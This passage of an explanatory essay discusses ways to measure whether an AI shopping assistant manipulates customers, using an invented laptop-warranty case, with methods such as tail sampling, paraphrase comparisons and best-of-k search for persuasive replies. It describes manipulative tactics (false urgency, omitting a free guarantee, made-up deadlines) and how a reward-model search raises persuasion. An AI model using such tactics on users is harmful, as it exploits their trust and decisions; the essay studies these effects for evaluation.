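All of these figures describe the proposal distribution and give no information about replies it would almost never produce. A reply with a probability of one in a million needs about three million draws for a 95% chance of appearing, so its absence from 299 draws cannot show whether it is rare or impossible. Some replies are impossible under common settings. Many services use top-p sampling, which at each step keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 90%. If a reply needs a token outside that group, no number of draws will produce it, even though the same model might readily produce it with a different prompt.

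Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a small sample can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without trying to get round the training. When they took only the single reply built from the model's most probable tokens, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automatic judge classified the replies, and its mistakes add up over so many draws. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, those errors alone would make 63% of requests appear to have received a harmful answer. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on that model's replies.

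Angell and colleagues also found a cheaper way to estimate small probabilities, called importance sampling. They draw replies from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, and then correct for the alteration. If q(x) is the probability of the reply x under the altered copy, p(x) its probability under the original, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k draws is

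(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

In the warranty case, the altered copy could be the same assistant with an added instruction to mention the guarantee. If 250 of 500 replies mention it, and those replies are on average one fiftieth as likely under the shop's own prompt, the estimated rate is 250 × 0.02/500 = 1%. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples this way than with plain sampling. The method requires the exact probability of each reply under both versions. The shop may be able to compute these probabilities, but an outside critic usually cannot. The method also helps only with a kind of reply that somebody has already identified.

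Even a precise rate may not hold for the next customer, who may word the question differently. Ordinary rewordings of a request changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. So the 1% for the guarantee might be right for "Should I buy the warranty?" and far off for "Is the warranty worth it?" Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that their own estimates of rare behaviour also varied substantially with the set of prompts. They offer the estimates as a controlled way to compare models and warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

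### Forecasting beyond the sample

Another approach is to extrapolate from the most extreme cases in a sample to the more extreme ones a larger sample would contain. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this for queries. It defines a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that a model's answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A developer who has tested 1,000 queries may want to know how high p will be for the worst of 100,000.

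Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the top of the range follows a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where ψ is the score that one query in n exceeds. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line. In effect, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor. If one query in 100 has a p above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a p above 0.1%, that factor is 0.75, and the line predicts 0.56% for one in 10,000 and 2.1% for one in 100,000.

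The main test by Jones and colleagues covered instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the instructions. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. But underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

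For the warranty, the unit would be a reply instead of a query, and p would be the share of users who buy after reading that reply. Because these shares are much larger than the probabilities in the chemical tests, a second experiment is a better guide to the likely errors. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts and forecast the highest probability, across all of them, that a model would choose a power-seeking or similar answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points when no prompt in the sample had raised the probability above one half. An error of 14 points would be larger than the 12-point gap between the warranty reply, at 40%, and the best of the 20 samples, at 52%.

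For the method to work on persuasive effects, the measurements would have to be nearly free of noise, among other conditions. Jones and colleagues could read p directly from the model's own probabilities for most of their tests, but a purchase rate has to be measured on users. Suppose 1,000 replies each sell to exactly 30% of users, and 200 people read each one. By luck alone, the best of them will appear to sell to about 40%. A line through the ten highest results would forecast still higher sales, even though all the replies are equally effective. The experiment would also require 200,000 users.

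The tail would also need the right shape. If 40% of users would refuse the warranty whatever they read, no reply can sell it to more than 60%, and a straight line will eventually pass that limit. With 45% for the best reply in 100 and 50% for the best in 1,000, the line gives 59% for one in 100,000 and an impossible 64% for one in a million. Finally, the most persuasive replies would have to work in the same way as those in the sample. If the ten best replies in the sample are all honest, they can't be used to predict a rare lie that works differently. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that the later queries come from the same distribution as the ones they tested. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applied the method outside the behaviour of language models and trained a model so that its tail would be easier to forecast, which may suggest that tails are not always easy to forecast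 without such training.

### Models that repeat themselves

Models tend to favour a few answers, so a sample misses more than it would if they spread their answers evenly. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each produce 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored pairs of replies for similarity, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's replies to the same request was above 0.8. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82 on average. Adding other companies' models may therefore increase a sample's variety less than one would hope.

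Jiang and colleagues compare these scores with a weak baseline, the similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between replies to unrelated requests. Any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than that. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared replies that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. Nobody has yet collected a matching set of human answers, and those might be repetitive too.

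Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 replies, 80.5% compared time to a river, sometimes along with other things. The other metaphors formed a long tail. Seven replies, or 0.9%, compared time to a book, so a random sample of 20 replies would include a book only about 17% of the time, which is close to the invented figure for the free guarantee. Much of the tail came from models that offered several metaphors in one reply. Among replies that gave only one metaphor, 85% used the river.

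Training is probably part of the cause. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the people who rate replies during training prefer familiar-sounding text, even when answers are equally correct. They show that, among equally good answers, this preference raises each one's original probability to a power γ greater than 1. With γ = 2, for illustration, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 98.8% and 1.2%. The number of draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer answer then rises from 29 to 245. Repeating the same answers may also help explain why researchers have seen smaller best-of-k gains in frontier models.

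A higher temperature offsets some of this but also produces more nonsense. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models and found sensible next words scattered among nonsensical ones far down the list of probabilities, so raising the temperature makes both more likely. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the loss compounds with length. If nearly all output must stay valid, the share of valid answers that a model effectively uses can fall by about half at every step where it has a real choice. For a paragraph of advice about a warranty, that leaves very little of the utterance space that sampling can reach.

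Changing the request works better. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the prompt asks for several replies at once, each with a probability. For poems, stories and jokes, this gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of asking for one reply at a time. In a test on a single family of models, it kept 66.8% of the diversity that the model had before its later training, compared with 23.8% for the ordinary request. The gain may not come from the stated probabilities, however. When people rated how much two jokes differed, on a scale from 1 to 4, the ordinary request scored 1.83, a plain request for a list 2.93 and verbalized sampling 3.01. For stories, the scores were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that on simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the right answers in up to 100 answers when asked for as many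 as possible, and 87.2% with verbalized sampling.

Text can become more varied without containing more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five prompts that asked for originality in different ways. All five increased the spread of the replies, and the strongest reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the replies that could be classified. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that chance could explain.

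A diversity prompt also causes a problem for judging manipulation, because it replaces the proposal distribution. If the assistant lists 20 varied answers on request, a reply's rank among them no longer estimates how often the assistant would have sold less. The probabilities it attaches to the answers aren't a reliable estimate either. When Zhang and colleagues asked for US states, the stated probabilities resembled how often each state appears in a large collection of training text, which can differ from how often the model would name it to a user. A reasonable compromise is to use the diversity prompt to find kinds of reply, such as the one about the guarantee, and then measure how often each kind occurs under the shop's own prompt.

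### Conversations of several turns

So far the assistant has replied only once, but a customer may ask about the price, then accidental damage, then refunds. With 20 candidate replies at each of seven turns, there are 20⁷ = 1.28 billion possible dialogues, even if the user always answers in the same way. If the user might respond in three ways after each of the first six replies, there are 3⁶ = 729 times as many, or about 930 billion. Testing each of the 1.28 billion dialogues on 200 different people would require more than 30 times the world's population.

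A researcher can sample whole dialogues at random instead of listing them all, but the coverage formula then applies to entire conversations. Suppose a sales tactic works only if the assistant takes a certain step at each of the seven turns, and it takes each step 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, the full sequence has a probability of one in ten million, and the researcher would need about 30 million dialogues for a 95% chance of seeing it. Checking each turn separately would not reveal the tactic, because each step is fairly common and may be harmless by itself.

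Sampled dialogues also need a second speaker. A researcher could use another model as the customer, but a simulated customer tends to have the same lack of variety. Zhang and colleagues tested this on conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to give to a children's charity, with models playing both parts. When the model playing the donor considered several possible responses at each turn, the amounts donated were closer to those of real people than when it answered directly. The model's language was still more complex than that of real people, and similar donations do not show that the simulated donors changed their minds for the same reasons.

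### Comparing whole policies

Researchers can avoid the branching by comparing policies instead of replies. A policy is whatever determines the assistant's reply at every point in a conversation, so giving the same assistant a different system prompt makes it a different policy. The researcher assigns each user at random to one policy, lets the conversation run, and counts purchases at the end. Suppose 2,000 users talk to the assistant under the shop's prompt and 36% buy, while another 2,000 talk to it under a prompt that keeps the facts but drops the instruction to sell, and 24% buy (again, invented figures). The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 9 to 15. The researcher doesn't have to list alternative replies, because rare replies and unusual customers count in both averages as often as they occur.

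This method measures the effect of an instruction, so a user cannot learn from it whether the reply they received was manipulative. It can also miss rare abuses. If the assistant invents a deadline for one customer in 100, and 60% of those customers buy instead of 24%, the overall purchase rate rises by only 0.36 percentage points, well within the margin of error. A researcher who suspects such abuse still has to read the conversations.

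Policies are also too numerous to list, since a system prompt is a text. The 100,000 prompts in Jones and colleagues' experiment were one model's samples of what businesses might write, and another model could have produced a different set. But a shop has usually considered only a few prompts, and a critic can ask to see them. The shop could actually have used the version without the sales instruction, last month's version or the supplier's default. It is harder to show that any one of the 1.28 billion dialogues was a real possibility.

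## Rewording a reply while keeping its content

Two replies sampled from the same assistant usually differ in both content and wording, so if one sells more warranties, the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible. In a paraphrase set, every member gives the same facts and reasons as the actual reply. If one member persuades more people than another, the wording must be the cause. Someone who reasoned perfectly would, it seems, make the same decision however the facts were worded. A reply that sells through its phrasing therefore seems to exploit the limits of people's reasoning.

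Suppose the warranty assistant, besides mentioning repair bills and satisfied owners, tells the user to buy the cover right now, before anything goes wrong. That sentence contains no fact about the warranty. A researcher could delete it, keep the rest and see how many users still buy.

### Building the set

The researcher starts by naming the feature to change, such as urgency, flattery or an appeal to fear. In practice, the instruction to the rewriting model defines that feature. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that a model told to make a response more helpful may change different things from one also told to provide additional information. Similarly, a model told to remove urgency could drop the repair bills too, since they are a reason to worry. Asking it to cut any phrase that presses the user to decide soon, and to change nothing else, is safer. This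 procedure does not suit a made-up deadline, which is a false claim about the offer, because deleting it changes the content.

Even a slight change of style can alter what a sentence claims. *Style over Substance?* (2026) rewrote scientific papers in different styles to see whether language models would review them differently. In one example, a research problem that "is challenging" in the original "appears challenging" in the low-confidence version, which a reader could take as a weaker claim and not just a more modest tone. The researchers warn that simply asking a model to imitate a style may change the content, so they check the rewrites for this.

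Changes in certainty need a separate check. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how language models distort certainty when they rewrite, showed participants a human-written scientific finding next to a model's version and asked which expressed the claim more confidently. Participants did not know that a model had written one of the texts. The same test would suit the warranty reply. Changing "repairs can cost hundreds of pounds" to "repairs cost hundreds of pounds" turns a possible expense into the usual one.

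Checking thousands of rewordings by hand is slow, so researchers often give the job to another model. Utting and colleagues compared speakers' own words with GPT-4o's alternatives and had a language model decide whether each alternative kept the speaker's meaning. They reviewed 400 of these decisions themselves and found 98.75% were right.

Their procedure also shows how to restrict a set to replies that serve one goal. In their example, a speaker says, "My boss confirmed that we were absolutely crazy." A goal-agnostic alternative is any sensible ending, including one about a rescheduled meeting. A goal-directed alternative has to do what the speaker set out to do, as "we were wildly off the mark" does. For context c, ending a and goal g, goal-agnostic alternatives come from the distribution p(a | c) and goal-directed ones from p(a | c, g). An ordinary language model provides only the first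 distribution, so they approximated the second with paraphrases that passed the check on meaning. They also added to the goal-directed set any ending written from context alone that happened to serve the goal. Finally, they matched the machine-written endings to the human ones in length and in how evenly the information was spread, which left 6,335 of 12,360.

The speakers then compared endings in pairs, and their preference for predictable wording was about seven times as strong against goal-directed alternatives as against goal-agnostic ones.

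In the warranty example, someone has to state the goal that the alternative replies should serve. If the goal is to sell the warranty, every alternative will be a sales pitch, and the actual reply may look mild by comparison. If the goal is to help the user decide, the alternatives can include a plain list of terms or advice against buying. Paraphrases must serve a much narrower goal, which is to convey the same facts and reasons as the actual reply. Even then, the strength of a claim can vary. For example, "wildly off the mark" is slightly milder than "absolutely crazy".

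The researcher then measures how many users buy after each version, in the same way as for a sampled set. In the invented case, 40% of users buy after the original reply and 31% after the version without urgency. With about 440 users per version, the researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

It also helps to know how much sales move when nothing important changes. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of AI agents that shop on a user's behalf, shows one way to measure this. It tested 24 paraphrases of the user's instruction and eight "placebo edits" that changed only irrelevant details such as filler words or clause order. If a placebo edit of the warranty reply shifted sales by four percentage points, a nine-point fall after removing the urgency would be weaker evidence that the urgency mattered.

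### Rewriting twice

A model told to change one thing seldom changes only that. It may also correct the spelling, shorten the text or smooth the tone, and any of these could affect sales. Reber and colleagues studied this problem using reward models instead of people as readers, which let them set up a case where they knew the right answer.

The researchers tested whether a reward model gives higher scores to film reviews that begin with a vowel, which should make practically no difference. They then added typing errors to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and corrected the errors without being told to, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions makes the vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again. The errors stayed corrected and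 the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly gives a difference of zero. Across all the reviews, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero as the researchers added more errors, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

The same correction works for the warranty. Let S(y) be the share of users who buy after reading the reply y, R₀(y) the reply rewritten without urgency, and R₁(y) a reply rewritten with urgency. A single rewrite gives

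S(y) − S(R₀(y)) = 40% − 31% = 9 points.

The researcher then has the model write urgency back into the version that lacks it, and 38% of a new group of users buy. The corrected effect is

S(R₁(R₀(y))) − S(R₀(y)) = 38% − 31% = 7 points.

Both texts in the second comparison have passed through the model, so any tidying it does to every text affects them equally. The remaining 2 points, between 40% and 38%, come from the model's other changes, perhaps cutting a friendly remark. An 80% chance of detecting this 2-point difference would take about 9,300 users per version, compared with about 720 for the main effect, the difference between 38% and 31%.

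Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right average effect if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and shift the score by the same amount whether or not the feature under study is present. The first condition probably fails for persuasive wording. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, found that models tended to shorten a text when making it less persuasive and to lengthen it a little when making it more persuasive. If the model cuts 20 words when it removes the urgency and adds 20 when it puts the urgency back, the two rewrites differ in length as well as urgency, and the 7 points include the effect of length. The researcher can guard against this by discarding pairs of unequal length.

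The other condition may fail too. Users might overlook a clumsy sentence in calm advice but find it suspicious in a hard sell. The model also restores the urgency in its own way, which may not match the original. If the original urged the user to act "right now" and the second rewrite suggests acting "soon", sales may have reached only 38% because the pressure was weaker, and the uncorrected 9 points would be more accurate. We can't tell from the three percentages whether this happened, so someone has to read the texts. Reber and colleagues accept that judging the quality of a rewrite is ultimately subjective.

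Their proof also concerns an average over many texts, where accidental changes cancel out. For a single warranty reply, the researcher should have the model make perhaps 20 pairs of rewrites and divide the users among them, so that one awkward sentence does not determine the result.

Double rewriting is still much better than comparing the sales from existing urgent and calm replies, because the urgent ones may also be longer or mention more repair bills. Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models and found that length seemed far more important when they sorted existing replies than when they used double rewriting.

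### How much wording matters

Pauli and colleagues collected 2,697 pairs of texts. They took short passages that already contained persuasive language from news stories, clickbait, political debates, online arguments and appeals for charity. Three language models rewrote half of them to be more persuasive and half to be less so, keeping them a similar length. Three people then judged each pair, choosing the text with more persuasive language and marking the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy. The judgments were spread fairly evenly over the three levels, with 32% marked heavy. The judges nearly always agreed that a toned-down text was less persuasive, but they agreed less often when a model had tried to strengthen a text.

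In a further test, all five models tended to tone texts down when they were told they were helpful assistants and asked only for a paraphrase, with no instruction about persuasion. When people compared LLaMA3's paraphrases with the originals, they rated the originals as more persuasive in their language, by an average of 1.13 on a scale from −3 to 3. So if a researcher asks for 20 plain paraphrases of the warranty reply, the reply will probably look like one of the pushiest of the 21, as almost any sales pitch would. A different prompt can reverse this result. When Pauli and colleagues told LLaMA3 that it was a tabloid magazine journalist, its typical plain paraphrase contained more persuasive language than the original.

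These judgments measure how persuasive a text sounds, which may not match how much it persuades people. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent experiments in which researchers varied the emotional language and apparent personality of an AI system that talked to people about giving to charity. The changes affected participants' trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations.

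Persuasion researchers were comparing pairs of messages to see which changed more minds long before language models existed. They have run 1,149 studies, with about 280,000 participants, on 30 choices a writer might face, such as whether to use rhetorical questions or strong language. The average effects are small, with a median correlation of 0.10. In the warranty case, the difference between 40% and 31% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09, and the corrected difference, between 38% and 31%, to about 0.07. These invented effects are therefore typical in size. They would still matter to a shop, because 7 points among 100,000 customers means 7,000 more warranties, or £420,000.

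Some of the 30 choices, such as how much evidence to give, change a message's content as well as its wording. The effect of wording alone may be smaller still, especially if the density of information in a reply persuades people more than its style. The effects also vary greatly between studies. For 28 of the 30 choices, the range that should contain 95% of future results includes effects in both directions, and accounting for the audience or the type of message does little to narrow it. Urgency that helps sell laptop warranties might put off people buying a washing machine, so a researcher has to test its effect on the reply in question rather than rely on results from elsewhere.

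*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that measured decisions instead of impressions. In it, 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. All participants saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction. Three quarters also read an explanation by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy, but they led people to follow the prediction more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

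The experiment does not isolate wording, however, because GPT-4o wrote each explanation afresh instead of rewording a common text, so the reasons could differ as well as the style. The explanations were similar in average length and reading difficulty, and Marusich and colleagues used only cases in which GPT-4o made the same prediction in all three styles. But they also acknowledge that the extreme versions contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so persuasiveness was not the only thing that varied. Participants could correct for a misleading explanation because they learned after every answer whether they had been right, whereas someone buying a warranty may not find out for years whether it was worth the money.

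### When it is reasonable to respond to wording

People think better of minced beef described as "75% lean" than of the same beef described as "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that, on a common account, people respond this way because "lean" has pleasanter associations, and the response is a bias because the two descriptions are logically equivalent. If that account is right, a seller who writes "lean" is exploiting a flaw in people's reasoning.

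Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that responding differently to two logically equivalent descriptions shows irrationality only if the descriptions are also "information equivalent". Two descriptions are information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Speakers do not choose their words at random, so listeners can often infer something from the choice.

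Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, make the point with probabilities. Let C be some background fact, and suppose that a speaker who has to choose between the statements "A" and "B" is more likely to choose "A" when C is true:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C).

It follows that C is more probable after the speaker says "A" than after the speaker says "B":

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B").

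An adviser who knows about laptops could tell a customer that one in ten needs a repair within three years, or that nine in ten do not. Suppose the adviser says "one in ten" 80% of the time if this laptop is less reliable than most, and 40% of the time if it is not (invented figures again). A customer who starts with even odds should then put the chance that it is less reliable than most at 67% after hearing "one in ten" and at 25% after hearing "nine in ten". The customer therefore has good reason to respond differently to the two statements, even though they describe the same repair rate.

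People do seem to draw such inferences. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants were given a full cup of water and an empty one. They were asked to pour half the water into the empty cup and then put either the "half-empty" or the "half-full" cup at the edge of the table. Participants chose the cup that had been full more often when asked for the "half-empty" cup than for the "half-full" one.

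Another experiment links these inferences to people's evaluations. Participants valued a basketball player more if they read that he "made 40% of shots" than if they read that he "missed 60%". A separate group guessed how well a typical player does, and those who had read the "made" version guessed lower. The researchers then gave these guesses to a third group, along with the full description that the player made 40% of his shots and missed 60%. This group's ratings differed in the same way, although nobody in it had seen a one-sided description. In a further study, the effect was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball and so needed no hint about typical players, but these people responded to the framing of a medical treatment as strongly as everyone else.

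McKenzie and colleagues also point out that people often have no exact preference that wording could distort. A customer might value the warranty at somewhere between £45 and £75. At a price of £60, buying and declining are both defensible, so wording that tips this customer towards buying has not caused a mistake. Some of the 7 points in the warranty case could come from such customers, and the rest from customers who took the urgency as a sign that the assistant knew of a reason to hurry, so the figure alone does not show that anybody reasoned badly.

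But this inference is sound only if the customer is right about how the speaker chooses words. Suppose the shop's assistant mentions the one in ten 95% of the time, whether or not the laptop is reliable. Its wording then carries no information, and the customer's odds should stay even. A customer who takes it for an honest adviser will still move to 67%. That customer has reasoned sensibly from a false assumption, and the assistant benefits. The assistant may therefore still be manipulating customers who respond reasonably to its wording.

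People make some allowance for a speaker's motives. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,211 participants, in which framing effects were consistently smaller when the speaker and listener competed than when they cooperated. Limiting the speaker's freedom to choose the frame reduced the effect only occasionally. A shop's customers may not make this allowance if its assistant presents itself as being on their side.

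A better test of the assistant would be to change the facts and see whether its wording changes too. The researcher could ask about a reliable laptop and an unreliable one, many times each, and count how often the assistant mentions failures. If it mentions them equally often for both, the customer can't learn anything about reliability from its choice of frame. A set of paraphrases can't be used for this test because they all describe the same laptop.

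The defence from information is weaker for choices between a certain outcome and a gamble, such as paying £60 now or risking a larger bill later. McKenzie and colleagues tested a well-known problem of this kind, about two programmes against a disease. Among participants who passed a comprehension question, 71% preferred the programme with a certain outcome when the description gave the number of lives saved, and 55% when it gave the number of deaths. Each version describes both programmes in the same terms, and McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has shown how that would convey information favouring one of them, so here they rely on the argument that people may have no exact preference.

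### Facts that every version leaves out

The warranty reply does not mention the laptop's free one-year guarantee, and rewording cannot reveal this fault because every faithful paraphrase shares it. In the invented figures, 40% of users buy after the actual reply, compared with 15% after a reply that mentions the guarantee. Some of that 25-point gap may have other causes, but it is far larger than the 7 points due to urgency. A judge that compares each version's meaning with the original should reject any reply that adds the guarantee, so the check on meaning keeps such replies out of the paraphrase set.

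Comparing a reply with its paraphrases can also miss the selective use of true facts. Suppose many owners are glad to have the cover, even though most never make a claim. An assistant could give only the facts in favour of buying, in plain prose, and removing urgency or flattery would change nothing because the reply contains neither. The comparison can miss a lie too. If the reply contains a made-up deadline and every paraphrase repeats it, all the versions may persuade equally many owners to buy.

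To find such a slant, a researcher needs a source of facts outside the reply. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) uses catalogue entries for books. It classifies an assistant's description of a book as amplified if superlatives or emotional language make the book sound more appealing than the catalogue warrants, and as understated if the description is so flat that it gives the reader no reason to be interested. Applying the same categories to sponsored books and to others shows whether the assistant favours the sponsored ones. The policy document and the laptop's specifications could serve the same purpose for the warranty, although a shop's own documents may leave things out as well.

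With such a source, the researcher can vary a fact in the same way as the wording. Suppose four groups of users each read a different version of the reply, with these invented results:

| | Share who buy after urgent wording | Share who buy after plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee not mentioned | 38% | 31% |
| Guarantee mentioned | 16% | 14% |

Mentioning the guarantee lowers sales by 22 points with urgent wording and by 17 points with plain wording. Urgent wording raises sales by 7 points when users do not know about the guarantee and by only 2 when they do. If enough users took part to rule out chance, this difference would suggest that the pressure worked mostly on people who lacked a fact they needed. That would be stronger evidence of exploitation than the 7-point increase alone.

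Somebody still has to choose which fact to add. The reply also leaves out the name of the insurer, the share of claims it rejects, the price of similar cover elsewhere and much else. A critic who wants a large effect can keep trying omitted facts until one produces it. Most people would probably agree that a shop should mention a free guarantee to a customer about to pay for cover, but they might not agree that it should mention a competitor's cheaper policy.

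## Searching for the most persuasive reply

To judge how persuasive the assistant could have been, a researcher needs the reply that would have sold the most warranties. Neither a sampled set nor a paraphrase set is built by searching for that reply.

The simplest search is best-of-k, the method Andreas and Klein used to choose captions. A program passes the conversation so far to a language model and draws k candidate replies independently. A scorer then gives each candidate a number that predicts how far it will persuade the user. The program sends the highest-scoring candidate to the user and discards the others. When the user answers, the program repeats the process with k new candidates.

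The scorer can be a reward model trained on past conversations or a second language model that plays the customer. Real customers would be more accurate, but testing replies on them is slow and expensive, so researchers use them mainly to train the scorer and check the result.

### What more candidates add

With a perfect scorer, the winner is simply the best of k random draws. A draw from a model is equally likely to fall at any percentile among that model's replies, so the chance that all k draws fall below percentile q (written as a fraction) is qᵏ. The winner's expected percentile is therefore

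∫₀¹ (1 − qᵏ) dq = k/(k + 1),

or about 92 for 12 candidates, 95 for 20 and 99.9 for 1,000.

The selection also changes how often each reply reaches a user. With k candidates, a reply at percentile q becomes k·qᵏ⁻¹ times as likely as before. With 20 candidates, the model's most persuasive replies become almost 20 times as common and its median reply about 26,000 times rarer. A reply at the 85th percentile, like the one about repair bills, keeps almost the same frequency. A shop can therefore change its assistant's behaviour a great deal without retraining the model. Percentiles among replies sampled through the shop's website would not reveal either this change or retraining.

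Percentiles don't show how many more people the winner persuades. If the true effects of the replies and their scores both follow bell curves, the expected gain over a single random reply is about

ρ · σ · mₖ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true effects, a measure of how widely the replies' effects differ. ρ is the correlation between scores and true effects, which is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for a useless one. mₖ is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The formula holds because a candidate whose score is z standard deviations above average has, on average, a true effect ρσz above average, and the highest-scoring candidate's z averages mₖ.

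With σ = 3 percentage points, the gains are:

| Candidates | mₖ | Gain with a perfect scorer | Gain with ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63 | 4.9 points | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.7 points | 2.9 points |

Going from 20 candidates to 1,000 takes fifty times as much computation and raises the gain by a factor of 1.7. Doubling ρ, the scorer's correlation with true effects, would double the gain, so improving the scorer usually helps more than enlarging the search. A weak scorer also removes most of the advantage in rank. With ρ = 0.3, the top-scoring reply of 20 is on average at about the 66th percentile of true effects, compared with the 95th for a perfect scorer.

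The invented warranty replies differ more than this. The 20 samples had purchase rates from 18% to 52%, averaging about 31% with a standard deviation of about 9 points. With that spread, a search through 20 candidates with ρ = 0.3 would gain 5 points on average and return a reply with an expected purchase rate of 36%. The assistant's actual reply had a purchase rate of 40% without any search.

### A search tested on voters

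The best evidence of how much such a search increases persuasion in real people comes from politics. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which UK adults discussed a political proposal with a language model that tried to persuade them. Some people took part more than once, so the 76,977 participants were 42,357 different people. The models argued for positions on 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between them and a control group that had no political conversation.

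To build their scorer, Hackenburg and colleagues took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment and cut each one off after every turn. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict other things, such as the user's next message, to prevent overfitting. The scorer chose among 12 candidate replies at each turn in the second experiment and among 20 in the third.

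The search raised the persuasive effect of two open Llama models by 2.32 points (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75), from a baseline of 7.3. The smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points, about level with the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Training the same two models to imitate some 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

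The search gained much less with frontier models of the time, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The gain averaged 0.63 points (0.21 to 1.05) across the two experiments, from a baseline of 9.8. The gain was indistinguishable from zero in the second experiment and 0.80 points in the third.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the developers' training makes frontier models more consistent, so their candidates vary less (a smaller σ in the formula) and the reward model has less to choose from. If we treat a whole conversation as a single choice, ρσ was about 1.4 points for the open models (2.32/1.63) and 0.4 for the frontier models in the third experiment (0.80/1.87). We can't tell from these figures whether σ or ρ was responsible for the difference. The reward model was trained largely on conversations with the August 2024 GPT-4o, so it might have scored newer models' replies less accurately. But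 in the third experiment, that version of GPT-4o gained the least, 0.3 points, while GPT-4.5 gained 1.3. The gap between those two could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the reward model did worse on unfamiliar models.

The study probably understates what a reward model can do, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. They randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values, and generated all its candidates from the prompt for that strategy, so the reward model could pick the best story but could not pick statistics instead. Candidates drawn from several prompts would vary more. For example, if effects have a standard deviation of 3 points within a prompt and the prompts' averages have a standard deviation of 2 points, the combined standard deviation is √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 points, and the gain from 20 candidates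 with ρ = 0.3 rises from 1.7 to 2.0 points.

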